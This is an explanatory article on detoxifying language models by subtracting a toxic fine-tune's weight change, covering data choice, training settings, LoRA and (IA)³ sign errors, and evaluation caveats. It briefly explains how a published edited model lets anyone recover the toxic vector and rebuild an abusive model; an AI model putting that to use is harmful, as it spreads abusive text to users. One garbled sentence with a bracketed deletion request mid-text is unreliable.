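# Detoxifying language models by subtracting a toxic fine-tune from their weights

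## What it means to subtract a toxic fine-tune

Subtracting a toxic fine-tune makes a language model write less toxic text by editing its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output. Researchers train a copy of the model on insults and abuse until it produces them readily. They calculate how that training changed the weights, then subtract the change from the original model's weights. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) reports that doing this to GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model, reduced the share of its outputs that a classifier rated toxic from 4.8% to 0.8%. The edited model is the same size and speed as the original and runs without a separate filter.

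### Where the toxicity comes from

The method started with base models, which are language models trained only to predict text, before any training to follow instructions. Given some text, a base model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software generates text by repeatedly drawing a token from these probabilities and appending it. Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next in the training corpus, which for most models is largely web text, including abusive text.

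Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, ran an automatic classifier over GPT-2's training corpus of about 8 million documents and estimated that 4.3% were toxic. OpenAI had already excluded a list of offensive Reddit communities when it gathered them. At least 40,000 of the documents still came from links posted to r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit had quarantined. Newer corpora have the same problem. A count over 3 million web pages in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) put toxic content at 4.1% of Common Crawl, the raw web scrape behind many training sets, and at 3.9% and 2.11% of FineWeb and C4, two filtered corpora. (That count includes sexual content and illegal activity, so it doesn't compare directly with the GPT-2 figure.)

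Even a few percent has a large effect. Gehman and colleagues took prompts that the classifier rated non-toxic and sampled 25 continuations of each from the smallest GPT-2. For about half of the prompts, at least one continuation was toxic.

A language model may even generate text that is more toxic than its training data. Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Leashing the Inner Demons*, measured an average toxicity of 0.133, on a scale from 0 to 1, in samples of GPT-2's training text, and around 0.21 in stories that GPT-2 Large wrote from creative-writing prompts. They explain that GPT-2 spreads probability more evenly over tokens than the training text does, so rare tokens, including many offensive ones, appear too often. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because toxicity stayed around 0.21 even when they sampled from only the ten most likely tokens at each step, which excludes the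 rare ones. The fiction prompts may also lead to rougher language than the average web page contains.

Retraining a model on a cleaned corpus is expensive, and the cleaning has its own drawbacks. Gehman and colleagues point out that classifiers overrate the toxicity of text by African American authors, so a filter that uses such a classifier would remove more of their writing. These problems are why researchers are interested in repairing a model after training.

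### Fine-tuning and the task vector

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of text. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's weights slightly with each batch to make the new text more probable. A toxic copy is the base model after ordinary fine-tuning on toxic text.

Wherever the weights end up, one can always write the result as the old weights plus a change. GPT-2 Large has 774 million weights, so the change is a list of 774 million mostly tiny numbers. Ilharco and colleagues named this list a task vector:

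τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

Here θ_pre stands for the weights before fine-tuning and θ_ft for the weights after it, and the subtraction goes weight by weight. The toxic vector is the task vector of the toxic copy. Adding it in full to the base model just gives the toxic copy back. Negation means applying it with a minus sign:

θ_new = θ − λτ

The scaling coefficient λ sets how much of the toxic vector to subtract. Suppose one weight is 0.500 in the base model and 0.530 in the toxic copy. Its entry in the toxic vector is 0.030, so with λ = 0.5 the weight becomes 0.485 in the edited model. The edit applies the same calculation to all 774 million weights and requires no further training.

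The toxic copy and the base model are two points on a straight line through the space of all possible weight settings. Negation moves along this line from the base model, away from the toxic copy, to weights that no training run has produced. Experiments show that these weights give a working, politer model, at least for a modest λ, but this doesn't follow from the algebra. The subtraction makes sense only between models of the same architecture, and Ilharco and colleagues always used models fine-tuned from the same starting weights.

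Fully fine-tuning a large model takes a lot of memory. To reduce this, *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) froze the original weights and trained a small add-on, now called a LoRA module. The module has two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is a low-rank change to a weight matrix. A LoRA module trained on toxic text is a compact toxic vector, and one can also reverse it by negating either B or A, but not both.

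### Measuring toxicity and damage

Researchers measure toxicity with classifiers because reading thousands of outputs by hand for every setting of λ is impractical. These classifiers are small neural networks trained on comments that people have rated. A toxicity score is a classifier's estimate of the probability, from 0 to 1, that a text is toxic. "Toxic" has a narrow meaning here, similar to how a forum moderator would use it. For Detoxify, the open-source classifier that Ilharco and colleagues used, a toxic comment is one rude or unreasonable enough that it might make a reader leave the discussion. Its training labels combine the ratings of up to ten people per comment.

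These scores are useful but biased. In the model card for *unbiased toxic roberta*, one of Unitary's Detoxify models, the developers warn that a comment containing swearwords will probably be rated toxic whatever its tone, even if it is a self-deprecating joke. They trained the model on Civil Comments, a large collection of rated reader comments, and Ilharco and colleagues took the text for their toxic copies from the same collection. The classifier and the toxic copy may therefore share a notion of toxicity, so the scores could somewhat overstate how well the method works.

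The other common scorer is Perspective API, an online service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Gehman and colleagues found that on small samples, its scores matched their own judgments fairly well for web documents (a correlation of 0.83) and less well for text written by GPT-2 (0.65). *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement. However, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service stays active only until December 31, 2026. After that, nobody can use it to rescore old outputs or score new models.

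The toxic generation rate is the share of sampled outputs whose toxicity score exceeds a set threshold, often 0.8. It depends heavily on the threshold and the prompt. Ilharco and colleagues sampled a thousand texts per model and started each with the words "I don't care if this is controversial" to make toxic continuations more likely. Their main result is therefore a fall from 48 toxic texts in a thousand to 8 when the prompt is mildly provocative. Gehman and colleagues instead measured whether any of 25 continuations scored at least 0.5, so the two kinds of figures shouldn't be compared directly.

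A low toxicity score alone proves little, because a model that outputs only blank lines also gets one. Researchers therefore also measure perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gave to each actual next token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/16 would have a perplexity of 16, the same as a blind guess among 16 equally likely options. Researchers in this area usually measure perplexity on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles.

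Perplexity on Wikipedia is one example of a control task, a test unrelated to toxicity that shows whether the edit damaged the model. It is a rather undemanding test, because a model can get worse at arithmetic and still predict encyclopedia prose quite well.

### Why start from bad examples

Developers usually improve a model's behaviour by showing it examples of good behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people write or rank answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, argue that examples of unwanted output are much cheaper to collect. Users report them and testers provoke them, partly with automated tools, whereas good answers often require hired writers. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) makes the same argument in nearly the same words, so the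 two papers hardly count as independent support.

The claim needs narrowing, I'd-rather-not-say-why text being easy to find.

[Correction: please delete the one-sentence paragraph above, which came out garbled. The text continues here.]

The claim needs narrowing, because inoffensive text is plentiful. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used rated comments, of which about 1.4 million were non-toxic and 160,000 were toxic. Demonstrations of what a model should say instead of something toxic are scarce, and a specification of good behaviour that covers every case is scarcer still. A collection of abusive text, by contrast, shows fairly well what one wants to remove.

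The central idea is to train a copy of the model on toxic text, which ordinary training does easily, and then subtract the resulting change in weights from the original model. Yao and colleagues instead used gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights during training to make harmful text less probable. That objective has no natural stopping point, since a model can always get worse at predicting something. After about a thousand batches of plain gradient ascent, their test model answered harmful prompts with whitespace and ordinary questions with nonsense. A toxic copy is still fluent, so subtraction at least starts from the difference between two working models.

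### From anti-experts to arithmetic on weights

Researchers first used toxic fine-tunes as a point of reference. In 2020, Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic documents to make it less toxic, and trained another copy on toxic documents to see how far such training could shift a model in either direction. They did not use the toxic copy to detoxify a model, but they suggested that future work try toxic documents as "negative examples".

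The next year, Liu and colleagues used a toxic copy as an "anti-expert" during generation. At each step, the base model and the anti-expert both score every possible next token, and tokens that the anti-expert favours become less likely. In the simplest version, the combined score is (1 + α)z − αz⁻, where z is the base model's score, z⁻ is the anti-expert's, and α sets the strength. This version needs no non-toxic examples. In a fuller version, which adds an "expert" trained on non-toxic comments, about 650 toxic comments were enough for a useful effect. At about the same time, Xu and colleagues used a method that required no collected comments. They gave GPT-2 toxic prompts, fine-tuned a copy on the 130,000 documents it generated, and used that copy to re-rank the original model's most likely tokens.

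In December 2022 Ilharco and colleagues applied the idea to the weights. Their edit, θ − λτ, equals (1 + λ)θ − λθ_ft, which is the anti-expert formula with weights in place of token scores. An anti-expert has to run alongside the base model for every token, while negation changes the weights once and leaves a single ordinary model. But negation requires access to all the weights, whereas Liu and colleagues could steer GPT-3 through OpenAI's public interface with a smaller anti-expert.

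In June 2023, Zhang, Chen and colleagues extended negation to LoRA and (IA)³ modules in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*. (IA)³ modules are small add-ons that rescale a model's internal activations with learned vectors whose values start at one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tried negation on a model trained to follow instructions. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, now list negation among the standard ways to remove unwanted behaviour by changing a model's weights. However, *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that plain negation did not effectively reduce toxicity in LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta.

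In its plain form, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Collect toxic text.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model, or a small add-on module, on that text.
3. Subtract the original weights from the toxic copy's weights to get the toxic vector τ.
4. Compute θ − λτ for several values of λ.
5. Measure toxicity and control tasks for each edited model, and choose λ.
6. Test the chosen model on fresh prompts, preferably with a different classifier.

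## Making the toxic copy: data and training

The toxic vector contains everything the toxic copy learns from fine-tuning, including things that aren't toxic. If the training text consists of angry comments about politics, the copy learns political topics and the style of a comment section as well as insults. The choice of text therefore strongly affects what the subtraction removes.

### Choosing the toxic text

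The toxic training data usually comes from Civil Comments, a collection of over two million reader comments. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned on comments with a toxicity score above 0.8. Zhang and colleagues used the same threshold, which left 32,464 comments, under 2% of the collection. Each score combines several people's ratings, so a threshold this high mostly keeps comments that the raters agreed were toxic. The comments come from real discussions, so they are a fair sample of ordinary online rudeness. For example, one calls someone a jackass and then complains about a veto and the cost of some consultants.

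Dynamically Generated Hate Speech, a dataset of hateful statements about social groups, is a better fit for reducing hatred of groups than data on rudeness. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, trained a toxic copy of GPT-2 XL on 25,150 examples from this dataset, covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. They left out disability to test whether detoxification carries over to groups that the training text never mentions.

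ToxiGen has about 250,000 toxic and non-toxic statements that language models generated and people curated. Much of its toxic text is implicit, meaning it demeans a group without swearwords or open abuse. RealToxicityPrompts has about 100,000 passages from the web, each split into a prompt and a continuation. Web text resembles a base model's original training data, so a copy trained on it has less new style to learn.

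*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* used these two corpora to make toxic copies of LLaMA-2-7B. Depending on the corpus, the filter kept examples with a toxicity score above 0.5 or a toxic label. Training counted only the model's errors on the continuation, not the prompt. This is sensible because many prompts are harmless and the copy only needs to learn the toxic text that follows them.

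The drawback of training the toxic copy on ToxiGen or RealToxicityPrompts is that researchers also use them as tests. A model that has had a ToxiGen vector subtracted may do well on ToxiGen partly because the edit removed that corpus's style. Lu and colleagues avoided this by training on one corpus and testing on another.

For a base model, filtered Civil Comments is a reasonable default, mainly because the best-documented results use it. It's unclear how much text is needed. Anti-experts, the toxic copies that steer a model during generation, worked with about 650 comments, but the negation experiments used every comment that passed the filter.

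### Which kinds of toxicity the text covers

A large corpus can still contain few examples of some kinds of abuse. In *DAPI*, Cho, Kim and Ko (2025) used Wikipedia discussion comments that could each have several labels. 8,449 were labelled obscene and 7,877 insults, but only 1,405 were labelled identity attacks and 478 threats. They trained a classifier on GPT-2 Large's internal activations to find a single "toxicity direction", then subtracted that direction while the model generated text. This method edits activations rather than weights, so it is only analogous to negation, but it shares the weakness that one vector has to represent every kind of toxicity in the data.

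The single direction reduced average toxicity by 48% on mainly obscene prompts, 47% on insulting ones, 41% on threats and 32% on identity attacks. Cho and colleagues then trained a separate direction for each category and picked the most relevant one at each step. This raised the reduction to about 70% for identity attacks and 72% for threats.

They attribute the gap to the imbalance in the data. That is probably part of the explanation, but threats were the rarest category and still fell more than identity attacks. Some categories may also overlap more with the rest. The separate directions for insults and obscenity were very similar at first (a cosine similarity of 0.76, where 1 means identical), while those for insults and threats were much less similar (0.25). A toxic copy trained mostly on insults would probably cover obscenity quite well and threats rather badly.

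The labels are also incomplete, since 5,707 toxic comments in the same dataset fitted none of the named categories. When Cho and colleagues dropped the direction for this group, average toxicity rose from 0.09 to 0.27, so balancing a corpus by its labels could still miss a lot of toxicity.

Results are more encouraging for groups that the training text leaves out. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same four categories of hate speech as Lu and colleagues and tested on ToxiGen, including its statements about physical and mental disabilities. They measured how often at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 for toxicity. On LLaMA-2-7B, the anti-expert method, a close relative of negation, lowered this rate from 0.59 to 0.45 for the covered groups and from 0.55 to 0.36 for disability, which was not covered. The reductions on GPT-2 XL were small, roughly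 10% for both.

Shao and colleagues' own method uses a small toxic model to help rewrite the toxic corpus, then fine-tunes on the rewritten text. This method also worked about as well for disability as for the other groups. They caution that their test changes the category of toxicity and is not a full test on text from a different domain. None of this tests negation directly, but together with Cho and colleagues' results, it suggests that the corpus should include different kinds of abuse and that mentioning every possible target matters less.

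### Toxic data for instruction-tuned models

Bare comments suit a base model, which continues text, but an instruction-tuned model is trained to reply to requests. Fine-tuning it on bare comments would teach it to be abusive and also to stop answering requests. The toxic vector would then contain both changes, and subtracting it would reverse both, with hard-to-predict effects on normal replies. The copy might also become abusive only when continuing comments, not when answering questions. The vector would then not capture abuse in replies, which is the behaviour that matters.

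Zhang and colleagues therefore built a dataset of instructions with toxic replies for Alpaca-LoRA, a version of Meta's LLaMA that follows instructions. They worked backwards from the replies:

1. They took toxic comments from the training part of Civil Comments to serve as the replies.
2. They asked GPT-4 to guess what instruction might have led to each of 103 such comments, and checked the results by hand.
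3. For each further comment, they gave ChatGPT five random examples from these 103 and asked it for a matching instruction. The prompt explained that the data was for detoxification.
4. ChatGPT sometimes refused because the comment was toxic, so they removed every output that was not an instruction.

This left 26,792 pairs. The chatbots only write the harmless half of each pair, which is practical because they would probably have refused much more often if asked for abusive replies.

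The instructions and replies don't always fit together well. For the comment about the jackass and the consultants, the instruction asks what criticism someone is making of a person who hired consultants. A good answer would describe the criticism, but the "reply" is the insult itself. A copy trained on such pairs learns to be toxic and, to some extent, to give replies that don't answer the question. This might help, since negation would then push the model away from irrelevant answers, but it makes the vector harder to interpret.

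The toxic module was trained starting from the finished Alpaca-LoRA module, so the difference between the two reflects the toxic pairs but not the earlier instruction training. The paper does not include a comparison with a module trained on bare comments, so its case for matching the format rests on reasoning alone.

Even with well-matched data, some of the copy's toxicity may not come from the toxic text. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) fine-tuned six instruction-tuned models on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content. They then ran each model on 2,400 prompts, many of them chosen to provoke toxic output. The share of toxic replies rose in five of the six models, including from 1.1% to 8.8% in Google's Gemma-2B and from 4.1% to 7.3% in Llama-3.1-8B. The sixth, Llama-2-7B,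 showed no clear change.

This is probably because further training of almost any kind weakens the developer's safety training. Llama-3.1-8B ended up close to its base model's 7.8%, but Gemma-2B ended up well above its base model's 5.0%, so the loss of safety training can't be the full explanation. The toxic vector of an instruction-tuned model may therefore contain a general loss of politeness as well as a push towards abuse. One could check this by training a second copy on harmless pairs with the same settings and comparing the two. The problem should be smaller in base models, which have no such safety training to lose.

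### Training settings

Making the copy takes only ordinary fine-tuning, so the choices that remain are the settings. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each update, an epoch is one pass through the data, and the batch size is the number of texts per update. The main published settings are as follows:

| Source | Model and method | Toxic text | Learning rate | Length | Batch size |
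|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilharco and colleagues | GPT-2, all weights | Civil Comments | 1e-5 | 5 epochs | 32 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2 Large, all weights | Civil Comments | 1e-5 | 5 epochs | 32 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2 Large, LoRA, rank 8 | Civil Comments | 5e-4 | 10 epochs | 96 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2 Large, (IA)³ | Civil Comments | 5e-4 | 10 epochs | 96 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Alpaca-LoRA, rank 16 | Instruction pairs | 1e-4 | 1,200 steps | 128 |
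| Lu and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned | Dynamically Generated Hate Speech | 1e-5 | 3 epochs | 4 |
| *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* | LLaMA-2-7B, DoRA, rank 256 | ToxiGen or RealToxicityPrompts | 2e-4 | 15 or 7 epochs | 256 |

(1e-5 means 0.00001. The rank is the inner dimension that a LoRA module's thin matrices B and A share, so a higher rank allows a more complicated change. DoRA is a variant of LoRA.)

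LoRA and (IA)³ train far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning does, so their learning rate, though fifty times higher, is less extreme than it looks. With 32,464 comments, the number of updates is similar, at about 5,100 for full fine-tuning and 3,400 for the LoRA run. The 1,200 steps for Alpaca-LoRA are nearly six passes through the instruction pairs.

The LLaMA-2 experiments used an unusually high rank of 256 and attached LoRA modules to all of the model's linear layers. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of attaching them to only two kinds of matrices in the attention layers, which relate tokens to each other. A larger module can learn more about toxicity, but it can also learn more of everything else in the corpus.

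That problem has led to work on cleaning the vector after training. In *Ethos*, Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024) try to separate the part of a task vector that encodes general knowledge from the part that encodes the unwanted behaviour, and negate only the unwanted part.

Lu and colleagues point out that plain negation requires training a separate toxic copy for each architecture, so the toxic copy of GPT-2 can't be subtracted from LLaMA-2. Their own method avoids this by using the toxic copy of GPT-2 XL to generate detoxifying text, which can then be used to fine-tune other models.

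### How toxic the copies become

The copies are much more toxic than the original models, but many of their outputs are still not toxic. Ilharco and colleagues found that their copy of GPT-2 Large produced toxic text in 57% of its generations, up from about 5% for the original. The rate was 54.5% for their copy of GPT-2 Medium and 62.9% for their copy of GPT-2 Small.

Zhang and colleagues used the same main settings for GPT-2 Large and got 50.2%. With a thousand samples each, chance would rarely produce a seven-point gap, so the two groups probably trained or sampled differently. Their LoRA copy reached 34.3% and their (IA)³ copy 20.5%.

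Even the fully fine-tuned copies wrote non-toxic text around half of the time. One harmless sample from the LoRA copy, which recommends that everyone share their opinions, scored almost zero for toxicity. Another sample scored 0.96, although the printed text only says that the writer refuses to choose between being a progressive and a conservative. The classifier's errors affect these percentages as much as they affect those of the edited models.

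### Whether a more toxic copy works better

The most toxic copy might give the best toxic vector. Ilharco and colleagues found some support for this in image models. They fine-tuned CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, on eight classification tasks and then negated each task vector to make the model forget the task. Tasks that had gained more accuracy from fine-tuning tended to lose more from negation.

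In the largest CLIP model, for example, fine-tuning raised accuracy at reading photographed house numbers by 39 percentage points, and negation lowered it to 52 points below its original level. For scene recognition, the gain was 14 points and the loss was 18. Their explanation is that a small gain leaves the vector without a clear direction, so its opposite has no clear direction either.

The correlation is loose, however. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on recognizing car models by 15 points, about as much as on scene recognition, but negation lowered it by 46 points. Starting accuracy also limits these changes, because a task that starts at 78% can gain at most 22 points and lose at most 78.

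By the same reasoning, negation will work less well if a model already shows the unwanted behaviour strongly, because fine-tuning adds little and the vector will be weak. Ilharco and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In such cases they suggest making a copy by gradient ascent and moving the original weights only part of the way towards it.

In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, plain negation lowered LLaMA-2-7B's toxicity from 79.1 to 73.1 on ToxiGen and from 51.4 to 17.3 on RealToxicityPrompts. The drop on ToxiGen may be smaller because the model was already more toxic there, but the evidence is suggestive at best because the two corpora also differ in other ways, notably in how much of their toxicity is implicit.

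In Ilharco and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, the most toxic copy unexpectedly gave the weakest detoxification. That copy was of GPT-2 Small, where negation removed about a third of the toxic outputs, compared with five sixths in GPT-2 Large. Model size is an obvious confounder.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem because all three of their copies came from GPT-2 Large. The fully fine-tuned copy was the most toxic, and negating it left 2.0% of outputs toxic. The LoRA copy was much milder, and negating it left only 0.1% toxic. The (IA)³ copy was the mildest, and negating it left 0.9% toxic. Three copies are too few to conclude that milder copies are better, but the toxicity of the copy clearly doesn't determine the result.

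A better explanation is that one can subtract more of the LoRA vector before the model gets worse at ordinary text. Subtracting all of a mild vector may remove more toxicity than subtracting half of a strong one. Zhang and colleagues used the largest λ that kept perplexity on Wikipedia text within 0.5 of the original. For the fully fine-tuned copy, this was 0.5, so they subtracted only half of the toxic vector. For LoRA it was 1.0, the highest value they tried, and perplexity had risen by only 0.23, so a larger λ might also have stayed within the limit. They suggest that small add-ons are less likely to disturb unrelated abilities because they change fewer parameters.

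The toxic copy's perplexity doesn't seem to predict whether its vector is clean. The fully fine-tuned copy predicted Wikipedia text almost as well as the original model (a perplexity of 16.46 against 16.44), while the LoRA copy was noticeably worse at 17.00. After negation, the LoRA version did better than the fully fine-tuned one, even though it used the larger λ. The only way to tell whether a vector is clean seems to be to subtract it and measure the result.

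A direct test would be to save a toxic copy after every epoch, negate each one so that perplexity rises by the same amount, and see which works best. The GPT-2 experiments compared only finished copies. For now, it makes sense to treat the copy's toxicity as a check that training worked. If the copy is barely more toxic than the original, its vector is probably useless. A toxicity rate three or four times the original's was enough for (IA)³, and there is little evidence that a much higher rate helps.

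### Storing the toxic copy

The toxic copy generates fluent abuse. The toxic vector is just as sensitive, because anyone can add it to a public base model to recreate the copy. With LoRA, the vector is a small file that is easy to share, deliberately or by accident.

Keeping the toxic vector private isn't enough if one publishes the edited model. The edited weights are θ − λτ, so subtracting them from the public base weights θ gives λτ, the toxic vector at a reduced scale. Adding this to the base model, after scaling it up if necessary, produces a toxic model. Rounding in the stored weights may make the recovered vector slightly inexact, but this is unlikely to offer much protection.

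The risk from a leaked toxic vector depends on what people could do without it. Training a toxic copy from public data is easy, and Hawkins and colleagues found that versions fine-tuned to refuse less were often among the most popular variants of open models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A leaked vector that makes GPT-2 rude therefore adds little risk. The risk is larger for a more capable model, or for a vector trained on something more dangerous than insults.

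In most cases, it is enough to restrict access to the copy and the vector, give the files names that make their purpose obvious, and keep them out of any folder from which software loads models automatically. After choosing λ, one can delete both and keep only the corpus and the training settings, which are enough to train a new copy.

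## Subtracting the change from full weights, LoRA modules and (IA)³ vectors

Full fine-tuning, LoRA and (IA)³ store the effect of toxic training in different forms, so the subtraction differs. After full fine-tuning, reversing the sign of every entry in the toxic vector is correct. Reversing the sign of every number in a LoRA module leaves the model exactly as toxic as the toxic copy, and doing the same to an (IA)³ module destroys the model's ability to predict text.

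### Full weights

For full weights, the edit is the element-wise subtraction θ − λτ. A program needs only one pair of matrices in memory at a time, so an ordinary computer without a graphics card can run it.

Rounding can erase part of the edit. Fine-tuning changes most weights very little, and many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.6, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.004 apart, so subtracting 0.001 from a weight there changes nothing. It's better to do the arithmetic in 32-bit precision and run the final tests in the format people will use.

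Shared matrices can also cause errors. Many language models, including GPT-2, use one matrix both to embed input tokens and to score the next token, and software may list this matrix under two names. A loop that edits the weights in place under every name would subtract the change from it twice.

### LoRA modules

A LoRA module leaves the original matrix W unchanged and adds a correction to its output. For an input x, the adapted layer computes Wx + BAx, so the product BA is the toxic vector for that matrix. Zhang and colleagues define negation by its effect on this output, so the negated module must add −BAx. Changing the sign of either B or A does this, but changing both has no effect because (−B)(−A) = BA.

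For example, take A = [1, 2] and B = [0.5, −1]ᵀ, where ᵀ means that B is a column:

| Matrices | Rows of the product | Correction for x = [1, 1]ᵀ |
|---|---|---|
| B and A | [0.5, 1] and [−1, −2] | [1.5, −3]ᵀ |
| −B and −A | [0.5, 1] and [−1, −2] | [1.5, −3]ᵀ |
| −B and A | [−0.5, −1] and [1, 2] | [−1.5, 3]ᵀ |

Zhang and colleagues also ran the wrong version on GPT-2 Large as an ablation, a test that changes one part of a method to see whether it matters. With the signs of both matrices reversed, 34.3% of outputs were toxic and perplexity was 17, the same as for the toxic copy. The algebra guarantees this result because the two minus signs cancel. If an edited model scores exactly like the toxic copy, this mistake is probably the reason.

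The scaling coefficient should also multiply only one of the matrices. To subtract half of the change, one uses −0.5B with A. Multiplying both matrices by 0.5 gives (−0.5B)(0.5A) = −0.25BA, which subtracts only a quarter of the change. This mistake is easy to make because Zhang and colleagues write partial negation as ⊖λθ, where ⊖ is their negation operator and θ stands for both matrices. The mistake would not affect their GPT-2 result for LoRA, where λ was 1.

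Most LoRA software multiplies BA by a fixed factor. In PEFT, Hugging Face's library for LoRA and similar methods, this factor is normally lora_alpha/r, where r is the rank and lora_alpha is a training setting. With a rank of 8 and lora_alpha set to 16, the change is 2BA, so subtracting BA by hand removes only half of it. Flipping the sign of B inside the module avoids this problem because the library still applies the factor.

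According to PEFT's LoRA documentation, GPT-2 stores its weight matrices with inputs as rows and outputs as columns, the reverse of the usual layout, so anyone subtracting BA by hand has to transpose it first. If the matrix is square, forgetting to do so produces a wrong edit without an error message.

Reversing the sign of B is also not enough if training changed anything besides B and A. PEFT can train a layer's bias terms, or whole extra layers, alongside the module. DoRA, the variant in the LLaMA-2-7B experiments, learns a separate magnitude for the weights, which does not change when B's sign is reversed. In these cases it is safer to merge the toxic module into a copy of the model and do the subtraction on the full weights.

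### (IA)³ vectors

An (IA)³ module multiplies activations by learned scales. Each layer has three vectors of these scales. Two act on the keys and values of the attention mechanism, and the third acts on the inner activations of the feed-forward network, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. A scale of 1 leaves an activation unchanged, so the change that training made to a scale l is l − 1. Negation reverses this change:

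l_neg = 1 − (l − 1) = 2 − l

Subtracting the change turns an (IA)³ scale of 1.3 into 0.7, so an activation that toxic training increased by 30% is instead reduced by 30%. Subtracting only a fraction λ of the change turns a scale l into 1 − λ(l − 1). With λ = 0.6, 1.3 becomes 0.82. The similar formula 2 − λl is wrong because it would give 1.22 and would turn a scale of 1, which training had not changed, into 1.4.

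Subtracting the change in an (IA)³ vector l still subtracts a weight change. Multiplying the output of a key or value layer by l is equivalent to multiplying each row of its weight matrix, and the matching bias, by the corresponding entry of l. For the feed-forward activations, the entries of l can multiply the columns of the next weight matrix instead. The edited weights are the same as those from the element-wise formula θ − λτ.

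Simply reversing the sign of every (IA)³ scale severely damages the model. In Zhang and colleagues' ablation, doing so at λ = 1 raised GPT-2 Large's perplexity from 16.44 to 843.83 and the share of toxic outputs from 5.8% to 8.7%. Perplexity was about 59,000 at λ = 0.6 and 3 billion at λ = 0.1. Smaller values of λ, which should make an edit gentler, probably did more damage here because the new scale was −λl. This approaches zero as λ shrinks, which wipes out the activation, whereas a harmless scale would approach one.

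A model that guesses tokens uniformly at random has a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, about 50,000 for GPT-2. The models at λ = 0.6 and λ = 0.1 were therefore worse than random guessing, yet both had a toxic generation rate of zero. Judged by toxicity alone, they would have been the best models in the experiment. The correct formula gave a perplexity of 16.92 at λ = 0.6.

### When the model already has an adapter

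The toxic module for Alpaca-LoRA continued from the model's existing LoRA module, so it contains both the instruction training and the toxicity. Negating all of it would remove some of the model's ability to follow instructions. If θ₁ is the original module and θ_toxic the toxic one, the toxic change is only θ_toxic − θ₁, and subtracting a fraction λ of it gives:

θ_merge = θ₁ − λ(θ_toxic − θ₁) = (1 + λ)θ₁ − λθ_toxic

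The edit used λ = 0.4, so the result is 1.4 times the original module minus 0.4 times the toxic one. The toxic module contains roughly the same instruction training as the original, so the subtraction cancels the extra 0.4 and leaves that training at about its original strength. The edit about halved the average toxicity score on toxic instructions.

The formula is correct when θ stands for full weights or the products BA. It generally fails when one applies it to B and A separately and then multiplies the results, because multiplying two sums creates cross terms such as B₁A_t that belong to neither module.

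A case with single numbers in place of matrices makes the error visible. Suppose that B₁ = 1 and A₁ = 1 in the original module, and that B_t = 2 and A_t = 1.5 in the toxic one. The original module then changes the weight by 1 and the toxic module changes it by 3, so toxic training added 2. Removing 40% of this addition should leave 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Three ways of combining the modules give three different answers:

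| Rule at λ = 0.4 | New B | New A | Resulting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine the products BA | | | 1.4 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.2 |
| Combine B and A separately | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Combine separately, with the minus sign on B only | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Combining B and A separately removes too little. The error is λ(1 + λ)(B_t − B₁)(A_t − A₁), which is small if toxic training changed either matrix only slightly, and zero if A stayed fixed. PEFT includes an optimizer, LoRA-FA, that keeps A fixed during training, which would make the separate calculation exact.

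Putting the minus sign on B only gives a worse result, at least in this example. The original change was 1, so a result of 1.2 moves the weight towards the toxic module. Zhang and colleagues' definitions, taken literally, lead to this version because they add modules component by component and reverse only B. With real matrices that changed little during toxic training, it would give about 1.8 times the correct module, which could still lower toxicity. The success of the Alpaca-LoRA edit therefore doesn't show which calculation produced it, and anyone repeating the experiment should check how the code combines the matrices.

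A simple way to avoid the problem is to merge the existing adapter into the model before training a new toxic module on top. The new module's product BA is then the whole toxic change, so reversing the sign of B is enough to subtract it.

### What merging software calculates

Libraries that combine LoRA modules offer both correct and incorrect rules for subtraction, and the rules' names don't make clear which is which. AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters*, the documentation for another adapter library, lists three strategies. The default, `linear`, combines B and A separately and would give 0.48 in the example. A strategy credited to Zhang and colleagues, `lora_linear_only_negate_b`, would give 1.2. Only `lora_delta_w_svd` combines the products and gives 0.2. It then splits the result into a new B and A using singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to break a matrix into simpler parts.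 This strategy doesn't support GPT-2.

These strategies can go wrong even with a single toxic module. With a weight of −1, `linear` negates both B and A, which is the mistake from the ablation. With a weight of −0.5, `lora_linear_only_negate_b` multiplies A by 0.5 and B by −0.5, so it subtracts only a quarter of the change. AdapterHub also normalizes weights by default. If a library normalizes by dividing each weight by the sum of the weights, a single weight of −0.5 becomes +1 and adds the toxic module at full strength. Passing `normalize_weights=False` prevents this.

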